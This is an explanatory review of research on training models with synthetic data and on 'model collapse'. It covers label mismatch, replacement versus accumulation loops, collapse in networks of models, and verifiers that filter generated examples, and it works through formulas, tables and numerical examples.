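Dohmatob and colleagues studied model size by passing the inputs through a fixed layer of random features and training only the output weights, with the number of features standing for the size of the model. When there are more examples than features, poor synthetic labels generally do more harm as models get larger, because larger models can fit the wrong rule more closely. The error peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples. Beyond that point, a larger model can reduce the harm but not remove it.

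In experiments with handwritten digits, the synthetic labels came from another network, with added noise. Larger training sets helped less and less as the synthetic share increased, and the error eventually levelled off. Larger networks did worse when trained only on synthetic labels.

They also trained small language models on children's stories, mixing the original stories with versions generated by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on the same collection. With synthetic stories in the mix, additional text reduced the loss more slowly, but the loss did not plateau within the experiment. The 1% figure comes from the regression theory, not from these language models. When trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and worse above about 30 billion. This fits the theory, since a model trained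 on a small dataset has more parameters than it needs to fit the data.

### Rewritten web pages and synthetic textbooks

A much larger study found that synthetic text can help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text came from unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model produced two main kinds of synthetic text: web pages rephrased as clear prose or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from keywords. The table compares the results with those for web text alone, for models with 1 billion parameters.

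| Training text | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No clear improvement |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss reached 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

A finer search found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30% in most larger runs. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and increased with scale. Pages rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model made better training text than those rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement and gave worse results for the clear-prose version.

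Kang and colleagues conclude that their results contradict some claims about model collapse, but that their results for synthetic textbooks partly support such claims. The second conclusion is doubtful. In the regression theory, harm from synthetic data matters more as the dataset grows, because sampling error shrinks while the error caused by mismatch remains. The mixture with one third synthetic textbooks showed the opposite pattern, doing worse than web text on small datasets and better on large ones. Its poor results on small datasets could simply mean that the textbooks cover too little of the language in the test set.

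The results for rephrased text don't disprove the theorem either, because its regression model assumes that the real training data have the same distribution as the test data. Kang and colleagues trained on raw web pages but tested on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text. The web text therefore has a mismatch of its own, which a second source with different faults can offset.

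In the mean example, suppose the web mean has a squared distance of 1 from the test mean, the synthetic mean has a squared distance of 2, and the two errors point in perpendicular directions. With unlimited data from both sources, a synthetic weight of one third gives an excess risk of (2/3)² · 1 + (1/3)² · 2 = 0.67, compared with 1 for web text alone and 2 for synthetic text alone. The best weight now stays at one third however much web text there is. If both errors pointed in the same direction, the best weight would be zero.

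Kang and colleagues compared how often individual tokens occur in each source and found that raw web text was the closest to the test set. The advantage of the mixtures must therefore come from something other than this simple kind of similarity, perhaps clearer writing or less noise.

The studies also differ in scale, since the theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data and Kang and colleagues measured losses only up to 200 billion tokens. When they extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, their fitted curves gave every mixture a lower loss than web text alone. The fit predicted the measured losses at 200 billion tokens to within about 0.4%, but this is weak evidence about an infinite limit. The results resemble the theory in one respect, which is that larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well, and the advantage of adding one third textbooks seemed to shrink as the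 models grew.

### When the generator has no extra data

A generator that has learned from other data can pass on some of what it learned. The generator in Kang and colleagues' study had trained on a large amount of text, and the brain scan generator had seen additional patients. Without such outside information, synthetic data may only repeat the sampling error of the real data, as in the earlier example with ten measured journeys. In the example of estimating a mean, if the generator's mean is the average of the 100 real examples, adding 900 synthetic examples to the real ones raises the excess risk from 0.100 to 0.109. The formula for the best weight doesn't apply here because it assumes the errors of the two sources are independent.

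Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four types of image generator from scratch on exactly the same images as the classifier. They then added between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images per real one and trained four types of classifier on six datasets, including medical images of skin and blood cells.

Their theory extends the bound from Zheng and colleagues to the excess risk. They also point out that, regardless of this bound, no mixture can reduce the risk by more than the excess risk of the classifier trained on real data alone. A classifier that is already close to the best in its class therefore has little to gain.

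The experiments partly confirmed this. On CIFAR-100, synthetic images from the three better generators clearly improved three of the four classifiers. The fourth, ResNet-18, was the most accurate with real data alone, and it gained little or became worse. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, where every classifier was already almost perfect, synthetic images made hardly any difference. But on the skin images, ResNet-18 gained the most from two of the generators, even though it gained the least elsewhere.

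To estimate the mismatch, Kua and Song compared each classifier's error on real test images with its error on new synthetic ones. Apart from sampling error, the difference cannot exceed the total variation distance between the real and synthetic data. If a classifier misclassifies 20% of real images and 5% of synthetic ones, the distance is at least 0.15. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger measured difference tended to help less. The measure can miss a large mismatch, because the true distance may be much greater than the measured difference.

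Part of the gain from adding synthetic images may come from longer training. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the training set, so adding eight synthetic images per real one also meant nine times as many training steps. For comparison, they added the same number of altered copies of real images, such as rotated, shifted or mirrored ones. These copies achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of steps and without a generator.

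## What happens when each model is trained on the output of the last?

A generator's errors can affect later generators as well as classifiers. A new generator trained on its published output inherits those errors and adds its own. In the simplest version of this loop, a first model learns from real data and generates a synthetic dataset, a second model learns from that dataset and generates another, and so on. The loop is called replacement when each later model trains only on the output of the model before it, and accumulation when each trains on the original real data and everything earlier models have generated.

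Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the damage that training each model on the output of the last can do. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), they reported it in language models, variational autoencoders and Gaussian mixture models. In early collapse, rare events vanish from the output. In late collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. Other researchers use the term for a prediction error that keeps growing. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), cites a count of at least eight definitions, and whether a loop collapses can depend on the definition used.

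### How rare outputs and variety disappear

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed a very simple language model under replacement, where each new model is trained only on the previous model's output. The model gives each possible next token a probability equal to that token's share of the training examples for the context. If a token has a true probability of 1% and the context occurs 100 times in the training data, there is a 37% chance that the token never follows the context. The model then gives the token a probability of zero in that context, and no later model can recover the token there.

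Variety, measured as the chance that two tokens drawn from the model differ, shrinks at a predictable rate. Drawing from a new model means picking one of its n training examples at random. With probability 1/n, both draws pick the same example, so the tokens match. Otherwise, they are like two independent draws from the previous model. The expected chance of a difference is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n in every round. For n = 100, it halves every 69 rounds.

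Eventually only one token remains, which Seddik and colleagues call total collapse. They proved that each token's probability of being the last one left equals its original probability. The 1% token therefore disappears in 99% of runs and is the only token left in the other 1%. Its average probability over many runs is still 1%, so the collapse can't be detected from the average.

Repeatedly fitting a bell curve has a similar effect. Each round draws M numbers from the current curve and uses their mean and variance for the next one. The usual estimate of the variance is right on average, so each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But the product of such factors tends to shrink. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50%, for example, leaves 75%. With M = 101, the variance in a typical run falls by about 1% per round. Ott proved that with a fixed M, the variance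 goes to zero with probability 1. This happens even if the sample sizes grow as 100, 200, 300 and so on. The variance can avoid going to zero if the sample sizes grow fast enough for the sum of 1/M over all rounds to be finite, as with 100, 400, 900 and so on.

The output of this loop loses all its variety, but the error stays finite in almost every run. As the variance shrinks, the mean moves less and less, so the Wasserstein distance from the original curve levels off. The expected squared distance still grows without limit, because the variance becomes very large in a few rare runs. Earlier papers took this growth as evidence of collapse.

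### Why replacement makes the error grow

In linear regression, the error itself can grow in every run. Suppose that the inputs are always real, as when people keep asking a model questions, and that only the labels come from the previous model. There are d input variables and n examples per round. The first model learns from real labels with noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions, to which the generator adds fresh noise of the same variance. Least squares then gives

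β̂ₖ = β̂ₖ₋₁ + (XₖᵀXₖ)⁻¹Xₖᵀεₖ

where β̂ₖ are the coefficients after fit k, and Xₖ and εₖ are the inputs and noise of that round. The second term is the ordinary estimation error of a single fit. Without the added noise, each model would copy its predecessor exactly and the error would stay where it was after the first fit.

The estimation errors of different rounds are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up. For normally distributed inputs and n > d + 1, the expected excess risk after k fits is

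k · σ²d/(n − d − 1)

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved in *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) that excess risk grows linearly with the number of successive fits. With d = 10 input dimensions, n = 111 samples per fit and label noise of variance σ², the excess risk is 0.1σ² after one fit and 1.0σ² after ten.

In 2020, before the term "model collapse" was in use, Awan and Cai warned that an estimate from synthetic data usually has twice the variance of the original estimate (noted by Dey and Donoho, 2024, in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*). By the same argument, the next fit has three times the original variance, the one after that has four times, and so on.

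### Why accumulation keeps it bounded

Under accumulation, the model in round k is trained on k batches of n examples. The least-squares fit to the older batches is β̂ₖ₋₁, and the new labels are the predictions of β̂ₖ₋₁ plus noise, so only that noise can move the fit. Because the new batch is 1/k of the data, the noise moves the coefficients only 1/k as far as it would under replacement and adds 1/k² as much squared error.

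If every round reuses the same inputs, this is exact, and the excess risk after k fits is

σ²d/(n − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, used this to prove that the error stays below 1.645 times the first fit's error, however many rounds follow. In the example, this bound is about 0.164σ².

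Ott extended the result to the case where every round uses fresh inputs. Round k then adds σ²d/(k(kn − d − 1)), which is slightly less than before, so the same limit holds. The table applies the formulas for fresh inputs to the example. It includes a third method that Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss, in which the latest model generates an entirely new dataset in round k, as large as the accumulated one would be.

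| Fits | Replacement | Larger new dataset each round | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.10σ² |
| 10 | 1.0σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.151σ² |
| 100 | 10σ² | 0.48σ² | 0.159σ² |

With larger new datasets, the error grows only logarithmically, but it has no upper limit. The extra data reduce the noise that each round adds, but errors from earlier rounds carry over in full. Accumulation works better because the real labels and early synthetic ones stay in the training set and keep the fit from drifting.

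Accumulating data bounds the error, but it does not make up for the missing real labels. After ten rounds there are 1,110 examples, 999 of them with synthetic labels. If all the labels were real, the excess risk would be only 0.009σ². Instead, it is slightly higher than it was after the first fit.

Dey and Donoho showed that, for large datasets, the factor π²/6 extends from linear regression to a broad family of models that includes logistic regression, even though the share of real data falls to 1/k. Their proof relies on the errors of all these estimates behaving, with enough data, like those of a normally distributed average. They assume that inputs come from a fixed, known distribution, so the result doesn't cover a generator that has to learn the input distribution too.

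### From the average to a single run

The average error can grow even when a typical run doesn't get worse, as the bell curves show, so Ott proved versions of both regression results that hold with probability 1. Under replacement, the coefficients follow a random walk because each round adds an independent step of the same typical size. In three or more dimensions, a random walk eventually leaves any bounded region for good, so with at least three inputs the error goes to infinity in almost every run. With one or two inputs, the walk keeps returning close to the true coefficients, but it also wanders arbitrarily far from them.

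Under accumulation, the steps shrink fast enough for the coefficients to converge in almost every run. They converge to a random value near the first fit, not to the true coefficients, so more rounds neither worsen nor improve the model.

### When the inputs are generated too

If a model also generates the inputs for the next round of training, it may stop producing some kinds of input. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, describe this as a collapse of the input covariance. Instruction tuning trains a language model on questions with good answers, and in their setting the model also writes the new questions.

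Their theorem is the trace formula from linear regression, which is exact for normally distributed inputs. Suppose that two features both have variance 1 in the real data. Their synthetic variances also start at 1, but the second halves in every round. After ten rounds it is 1/1,024, which raises the trace from 2 to 1,025 and makes the excess risk more than 500 times as high for the same number of examples. In general, the error grows without limit if the synthetic variance goes to zero in a direction where real inputs still vary.

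The theorem assumes that the variance shrinks, without explaining why. Ott's result for bell curves gives a reason under replacement, where repeated sampling alone drives the variance to zero. The theorem also assumes that all labels follow the true coefficients, so the harm it describes comes only from narrow inputs, whereas the regression loop isolates the effect of noisy labels.

In theory, the remedy is to add random noise to the inputs before labelling them. If this keeps the variance in every direction above some value v, the trace is at most the total real variance divided by v. In the example, noise of variance 0.1 in both features would limit the trace to about 11, even if the second feature had stopped varying altogether. If the noise were added after labelling, the labels would no longer fit the inputs.

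For text, Luo and colleagues use a rough equivalent. When the model writes a question, they multiply each candidate token's probability by its rank to the power 0.75, then rescale the results. This raises the probability of the tenth most likely token relative to the first by a factor of 5.6. Their full method, KITE, also directs the questions towards skills in which the model seems weak, then keeps those on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately.

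The researchers tested KITE on five language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote 2,000 questions, KITE selected 500, and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, checked and corrected the answers. They then retrained the original model on the human data and all the questions so far. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Self-Instruct is an older method in which the model invents new tasks from a few examples.

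| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.45% | 72.86% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54% | 60.70% | 60.04% | 61.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32% | 47.48% | 46.70% | 48.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45% | 44.55% | 43.90% | 45.23% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22% | 58.45% | 57.56% | 59.19% |

Adding Self-Instruct questions to the human data reduced every model's accuracy, although it stayed higher than before training. Luo and colleagues also estimated Llama-3-8B's skills in school arithmetic before and after training on ordinary synthetic questions. Skills that were already strong, such as handling money, improved, while algebra and scheduling got worse. The researchers call this a "polarization of competence". The estimates are rough because a language model labeled the skills each question requires.

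The covariance theorem explains little of this, because in its linear model, adding correctly labelled examples to the original data can never increase the expected error, however narrow the new inputs are. The loss may have occurred because the brief fine-tuning could change the model only to a limited extent, so fitting the common types of question made it worse at the rare ones, as in a misspecified model.

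The noise that the theory recommends also contributes little to the improvement. On Llama-3-8B, the full KITE method reached 45.2% accuracy. Removing the noise lowered this to 44.9%, while removing the focus on weak skills lowered it to 43.2%. A separate test on Wikipedia text gives the theory somewhat more support. Over five rounds of training on ordinary generated text, the model became steadily worse at predicting real text. Its performance remained stable when training used KITE's noise and selection without the focus on weak skills.

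Ott uses the term "context collapse" for a related loop without retraining. A language model reads its own earlier output as it writes, so a long chain of reasoning can gradually degrade the context that each new step depends on.

### Models that learn from one another

In practice, a model may learn from the output of several others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. All the models have the same target distribution, and in each round they retrain only on newly received data. A model collapses if the ratio of its risk to that of a model trained on the same number of real examples grows without limit over the rounds.

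Whether a model collapses depends on where its training data come from. Real data are a stable source, and so is a model that never retrains. If a group of models keeps retraining without data from a stable source, either directly or through other models, every model in the group collapses. Any model that learns from the group, directly or through others, also collapses. The remaining models do not collapse.

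| Pattern of exchange | Result |
|---|---|
| A model trains only on its own latest output | It collapses |
| A model trains on its own output and fresh real data | It is safe |
| Three models train only on one another | All three collapse |
| A fourth model trains on real data and on one of those three | It collapses |
| Several students learn from a fixed teacher and from one another | All are safe |
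| The same, but the teacher also learns from a student | Teacher and students all collapse |

In the last case, one extra arrow turns the teacher from a stable source into part of a group cut off from real data. Giving real data to one student prevents the collapse only if a chain of arrows leads from that student back to the teacher. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the teacher and one student learn only from each other. The other students all learn from these two and collapse, even though one of them also receives real data.

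The fourth model's collapse may seem surprising, since real data can make up most of its training set. Suppose a model that trains only on its own output supplies 10% of a second model's data, and the rest is real. The second model's coefficients are then pulled a tenth of the way towards the first model's, so it takes on 0.1², or 1%, of the first model's squared error. In the earlier example with d = 10 and n = 111, the first model's error is 1.0σ² after ten rounds, which adds only 0.01σ² to the second model's own 0.1σ². The added error grows without bound, but at this rate it takes a hundred rounds to equal the second model's own error and a thousand to reach 1.0σ².

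When a model is trained on a mix of its own output and fresh real data, its error stays bounded because part of the old error disappears in each round. If half of the data are its own output, only a quarter of the squared error carries over, and the total settles at about 0.1σ²/(1 − 0.25) = 0.13σ². If its own output makes up 90% of the data, the total settles at 0.53σ².

Wu and colleagues proved the rule for linear regression with finite samples, and for a wide class of other estimates as the samples grow. They assume that every arrow carries at least a fixed share of the receiving model's data. For the safe models, they also assume the models would be about equally accurate if all were trained on real data. A safe model can still be inaccurate. For example, a fixed teacher trained on little data is a stable source, but its students inherit its errors.

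Accumulation also fares worse under their definition than under a limit on the error. They represent accumulation as a series of models, one for each round, and for any fixed number of rounds none of them collapses. But as the rounds continue, the error under accumulation stays near 0.16σ², while training on equally many real examples would reduce it towards zero. The error under accumulation is about 17 times the error with real examples after ten rounds, and about 176 times after a hundred.

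### Is replacement or accumulation more realistic?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that accumulation is closer than replacement to how developers build large models. The training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third, and machine-written text was presumably added to the older human text without replacing it. Seddik and colleagues, who proved that replacement leads to total collapse, also considered complete replacement unlikely in practice and treated it as a worst case.

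An advantage of replacement is that it keeps the training set the same size, so differences in the amount of data don't confound comparisons between rounds. Replacement is also realistic where people cannot keep the original data. For example, researchers who receive only synthetic health records have no real ones to accumulate. If they train a new generator on those records and pass on its output, they are replacing the data.

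Experiments from 2024 confirmed that the difference between replacing and accumulating data matters for neural networks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories, then trained new models on the stories these produced. The loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. The original stories, which served as the real data, were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Diffusion models for the shapes of molecules gave a similar result, although most of the damage from replacement occurred in the first synthetic round.

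Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. The regression theory doesn't predict this loss, perhaps because it assumes that the model class contains the true rule.

Both versions of the loop leave out the new real data that people keep producing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, added such data to the accumulating loop for bell curves. In each round, a share α of the new batch comes from the latest model and the rest is real. The next model learns from all the data so far, with no labels showing which examples are real.

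The new real examples pull the estimated mean towards the true one, while the synthetic examples hold it where it is. With N examples in total, the squared error remaining from the initial estimate falls roughly as N^(−2(1 − α)). Random variation in the new examples adds an error that falls as 1/N, and the slower of the two determines the overall rate. The error therefore falls at the same rate as with real data alone if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more slowly if more than half is. Halving the squared error then takes 4 times as much data for α = 0.75, 32 times as much for α = 0.9, and about 10¹⁵ times as much for α = 0.99.

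The estimates therefore converge to the truth for any fixed α below 1, but possibly too slowly to be useful. They can converge even if the real share goes to zero. With batches of equal size, they converge exactly when the sum of (1 − αₜ)/t over all rounds t is infinite. A real share that falls as 1/ln t meets this condition, but 1/√t falls too fast. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

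Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right about data from the web. Collapse, in the sense of error growing without limit, seems unlikely as long as old data remain in use, but a high synthetic share can still greatly reduce accuracy. In a simulation with a million examples, 90 to 95% of them synthetic, identifying the real ones would have been equivalent to increasing the effective amount of data about a thousandfold. Seddik and colleagues had recommended using far less synthetic than real data, but they studied models trained on a fixed real dataset and the output of the latest model, with no new real examples.

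Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 photographs in this way. For every α below 1, later models' images stayed closer to the real ones than the first model's did, by a standard measure of image quality. With no new real images, quality never rose above its first-round level, but the decline was limited. At α = 0.25, the improvement closely matched that with real images alone. With a large α, quality stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory doesn't predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method and small model may be responsible.

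## Can a better learning rule or a check on the data prevent the loss?

Most of the retraining loops described so far weight every training example equally. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, asked whether another learning rule could do better in the accumulating loop that Turgeman and Tirer studied. In that loop, a share α of each round's new data comes from the latest model, and the learner cannot distinguish those examples from the rest. In the classification version, the inputs are always real and the model supplies only labels, so any lasting harm must come from label mismatch.

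### Why equal weights can be beaten

Amin and colleagues began with the task of estimating a mean μ. The average of the new data in round t is

X_t = αY_{t−1} + (1 − α)μ + U_t

where Y_{t−1} is the previous estimate and U_t is a random error with variance σ². The first round has only real data. If every round counts equally, the variance of the estimate after t rounds is

V_t = ((t − 1 + α)/t)² · V_{t−1} + σ²/t²

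The numerator is t − 1 + α because the previous estimate represents t − 1 rounds and also makes up a share α of the newest one. The variance falls as 1/t when α is below 1/2, but only as t^(−2(1 − α)) when α is above 1/2. Turgeman and Tirer found this for bell curves, and Amin and colleagues proved it for almost any distribution. When α is exactly 1/2, the recursion gives (ln t)/t, although the published theorem leaves out the logarithm.

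When α is 1, the variance rises towards 1.645σ², the limit for accumulation. Using only the first round would keep it at σ², because later rounds only add noise to earlier estimates. For α slightly below 1, Amin and colleagues gave the first round a weight of 1 and every later round a weight of 1 − α, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. They proved that this works better than equal weights when α is close enough to 1.

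A learner that knows α can do better still. Subtracting αY_{t−1} from X_t and dividing by 1 − α gives μ plus an error of U_t/(1 − α), which doesn't depend on earlier estimates. Combining these corrected averages with the first round in the best proportions gives a variance of

σ²/(1 + (t − 1)(1 − α)²)

The variance falls as 1/t for every α below 1. Amin and colleagues proved that no choice of weights makes it fall faster for normally distributed data. The table gives the variance for α = 0.9, in units of σ².

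| Method | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| More weight on the first round | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Subtracting the model's share | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Real data only | 0.10 | 0.001 |

### A mistake that feeds itself

With equal weights, the estimated mean still converges to the true mean whenever α is below 1, but Amin and colleagues proved that in classification, ERM may never converge to the truth. In their example, the input is −1, 0 or 1. The input 0 has probability 1/n, where n is the number of examples per round, and the other two are equally likely. The model class consists of threshold rules, and the true rule labels −1 negative and both 0 and 1 positive.

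The first round omits the input 0 with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n. In that case, every threshold between −1 and 1 fits the data perfectly. If ERM breaks the tie by choosing the midpoint, the resulting classifier wrongly labels 0 negative.

From then on, each label for the input 0 comes from the mistaken model with probability α and from reality with probability 1 − α. ERM predicts the majority label so far, so the mistake lasts as long as wrong labels outnumber right ones. The lead of wrong labels over right ones is a random walk that starts at zero, rises by one with probability α and falls by one with probability 1 − α.

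Let h be the probability that this walk ever drops one step below its current level. Either it drops immediately, or it first rises and then has to drop two steps:

h = (1 − α) + αh²

The solutions are 1 and (1 − α)/α, and for α above 1/2, h is the smaller one. The wrong labels stay ahead forever if the first step is upwards and the walk never returns to zero. The probability of this is

α(1 − h) = 2α − 1

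With α = 0.75, a mistake from the first round has at least a 50% chance of lasting forever. If α is 1/2 or less, the walk is certain to return to zero, so this example gives no lower bound.

Inserting this probability into the theorem from Amin and colleagues gives a long-run average error of at least (2α − 1)/(8n), which is only 0.0006 for n = 100 and α = 0.75. The factor of 1/8 makes the bound hold for batches as small as two examples. For n = 100, the same argument gives a bound of about 0.0018, which means that at least 18% of runs remain stuck with an error of 1%. With only real labels, the chance of not having seen the input 0 after ten rounds would be about 0.004%.

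The floor also shrinks as batches grow, because the example makes the probability of the rare input depend on n. An input with a fixed probability would soon appear in a larger batch. But real data contain many rare kinds of input, and some will probably be about as rare as the example requires.

Classification differs from estimating a mean because a classifier rounds its answer to a single label. Each new estimate of a mean moves slightly towards the truth, and the next round's data reflect that movement. But a classifier trained on three right labels and seven wrong ones gives the wrong answer every time, so the labels it supplies for the next round don't reflect the three right ones.

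### Learning where the last model is wrong

Amin and colleagues describe two algorithms that do converge to the true rule for every α below 1. One occasionally releases a classifier that labels inputs at random. In the next round, the classifier's labels are right half the time, so a label from that round is right with probability 1 − α/2. For α = 0.9, this is only 55%, but the errors are unrelated to the inputs, and ERM on these rounds alone converges to the true rule.

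With 100 examples per round, the algorithm would release the random classifier about twice in the first hundred rounds. The bound on the algorithm's error falls roughly as t^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Amin and colleagues call the occasional release of a useless classifier unrealistic and present the algorithm mainly as a simple proof that convergence is possible.

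The better algorithm compares each new label with the last model's prediction for that input. If the two differ, the label must be real, and the model must be wrong there. If they agree, the label may have come from the model, so it can't confirm that the model is right. The algorithm therefore has some inputs known to be in the region where the model is wrong, and many others that may or may not be. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples, and known methods can estimate the region. Reversing the last model's predictions inside the estimated region gives the next model.

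In the example with three inputs, one positive label for input 0 proves that the model is wrong, even if ERM has already counted a hundred negative labels for that input.

Contradictions become rare as the model improves. If it is wrong on 2% of inputs and α is 0.9, only two new examples in a thousand contradict it. The algorithm therefore keeps each model for many rounds, until it has enough contradictions to aim for half the error. For a class with VC dimension d, the bound on the error is of the order of

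√(d/((1 − α)nt))

ignoring logarithms. Halving it takes four times as many rounds, compared with about twice as many if all labels were real. Releasing a poor model in every round except the last would restore the faster rate, because a model that makes more mistakes attracts more contradictions. But all the models before the last would then be bad.

This guarantee needs several conditions that may not hold in practice:

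- Some rule in the class must be right on every input, and real labels must contain no errors. Otherwise one human slip would count as proof that the model is wrong.
- All synthetic labels must come from the latest model, and the learner must be able to look up that model's answers. Text on the web comes from many models of different ages.
- The algorithm needs to know α, because α determines how long it keeps each model.
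- The theorem ignores computing time, and searching the whole model class could take far too long.

The learner could estimate α by releasing an "always negative" classifier for one round and an "always positive" classifier for another. The shares of labels that contradict the released classifier in each round should add up to about 1 − α.

### Filtering out wrong labels

A verifier can also provide outside information about which synthetic examples are right. It accepts or rejects each example, and training uses only the accepted ones. The verifier can be a person, a stronger model or a program that runs generated code against tests.

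A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. In Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, the inputs are real and a generator gives a share u of them the wrong yes-or-no label. The verifier keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the new classifier agrees with the best possible one everywhere if

u < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and nowhere if u is larger. The condition simply means that the right labels must outnumber the wrong ones after filtering. If φ is 0.8 and ψ is 0.3, the limit is 0.73, so the method works even with a generator that is wrong 60% of the time. Without a verifier, the limit is 0.5.

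The theorem assumes a high-dimensional setting in which inputs of the same class are practically interchangeable, so only the total numbers of correct and incorrect labels matter. In practice, a generator may always mislabel one kind of patient, and correct labels for other patients would not fix that. This problem may be reflected in simulations by Feng and colleagues, where training on about 10,000 examples accepted by a slightly inaccurate verifier gave better results than training on more.

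The sudden jump at the limit also requires unlimited data. In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024) derived the accuracy when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. They found the same limit but a gradual transition around it. The table illustrates this with a very simple classifier, which theirs approaches as the ridge penalty becomes large. The example uses 100 features, with φ at 0.8 and ψ at 0.3, and the best possible accuracy is 84%.

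| Wrong labels before filtering | 1,000 generated examples | 100,000 generated examples | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| 70% | 56% | 79% | 84% |
| 80% | 36% | 17% | 16% |

El Firdoussi and colleagues also modeled errors in the synthetic inputs. Their generator estimates the covariance of the features from a limited number of real examples. With 500 features and a true variance of 1 in every direction, a generator trained on 500 examples produces inputs whose variance ranges from near 0 to about 4, depending on the direction. With 50,000 examples, the range narrows to between about 0.8 and 1.2. Checking labels doesn't correct this mismatch in the inputs, so some accuracy is lost even with a perfect verifier.

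In one experiment, researchers trained the language model Falcon 2 11B on 5,000 human comparisons between a safer and a less safe answer, then added up to 35,000 synthetic ones. They deliberately reversed a tenth or half of the synthetic comparisons. With a verifier that kept 90% of the correct comparisons and 20% of the reversed ones, the model became steadily safer as the synthetic data grew. If half the comparisons start out reversed, this verifier reduces that share to 18%. A "weak" verifier kept half of each kind, which is the same as discarding data at random, and it generally led to worse results unless the synthetic set was very large.

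### Generating good answers without recognizing them

Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 how much a verifier can improve a model's answers. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a program can check every answer. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was this accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was this accurate for only 19.2%.

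A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. When the verifier let some inaccurate answers through, the new model still beat the generator if the limit 1/(1 + ψ/φ) was above about 0.65. At 0.65, the filter keeps 54% of the inaccurate answers, and only a third of the kept answers are accurate.

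The theorem would have required a limit of about 0.80, because 80% of the generator's answers were inaccurate, meaning off by more than 1%. But nearly half of all answers were off by only 1% to 2%, so they still carried useful information.

Filtered data can still harm a model that is already better than the data. With a tolerance of 2%, one model's accuracy fell from 93% of matrices to 87.3% after fine-tuning on a million answers, each picked from 50 candidates.

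### How filtering can beat the generator in regression

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyzed the effect of a filter in linear regression. The generator is a least-squares fit to n real examples with d features and noise of variance 1. It labels m new inputs from the real distribution, adding random noise with standard deviation τ to each prediction. A verifier accepts a label if it lies within δ of the true average value at that input, without revealing that value. A new least-squares fit uses only the accepted examples.

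Without the verifier, errors add up as they do under replacement. The excess risk is on the order of d/n + dτ²/m, where the first term comes from the generator and the second from the added noise.

With the verifier, most of the generator's error can disappear. Suppose the true value at some input is 10, the generator predicts 10.1, τ is 1 and δ is 0.2. The generated labels scatter around 10.1, but the verifier accepts only those between 9.8 and 10.2. Over such a short interval, the bell curve is almost flat, so the accepted labels average about 10.001. In general, a tight filter leaves a fraction δ²/(3τ²) of the generator's error. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the filter accepts k labels, the new excess risk is about

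(d/n) · (δ/τ)⁴/9 + dδ²/(3k)

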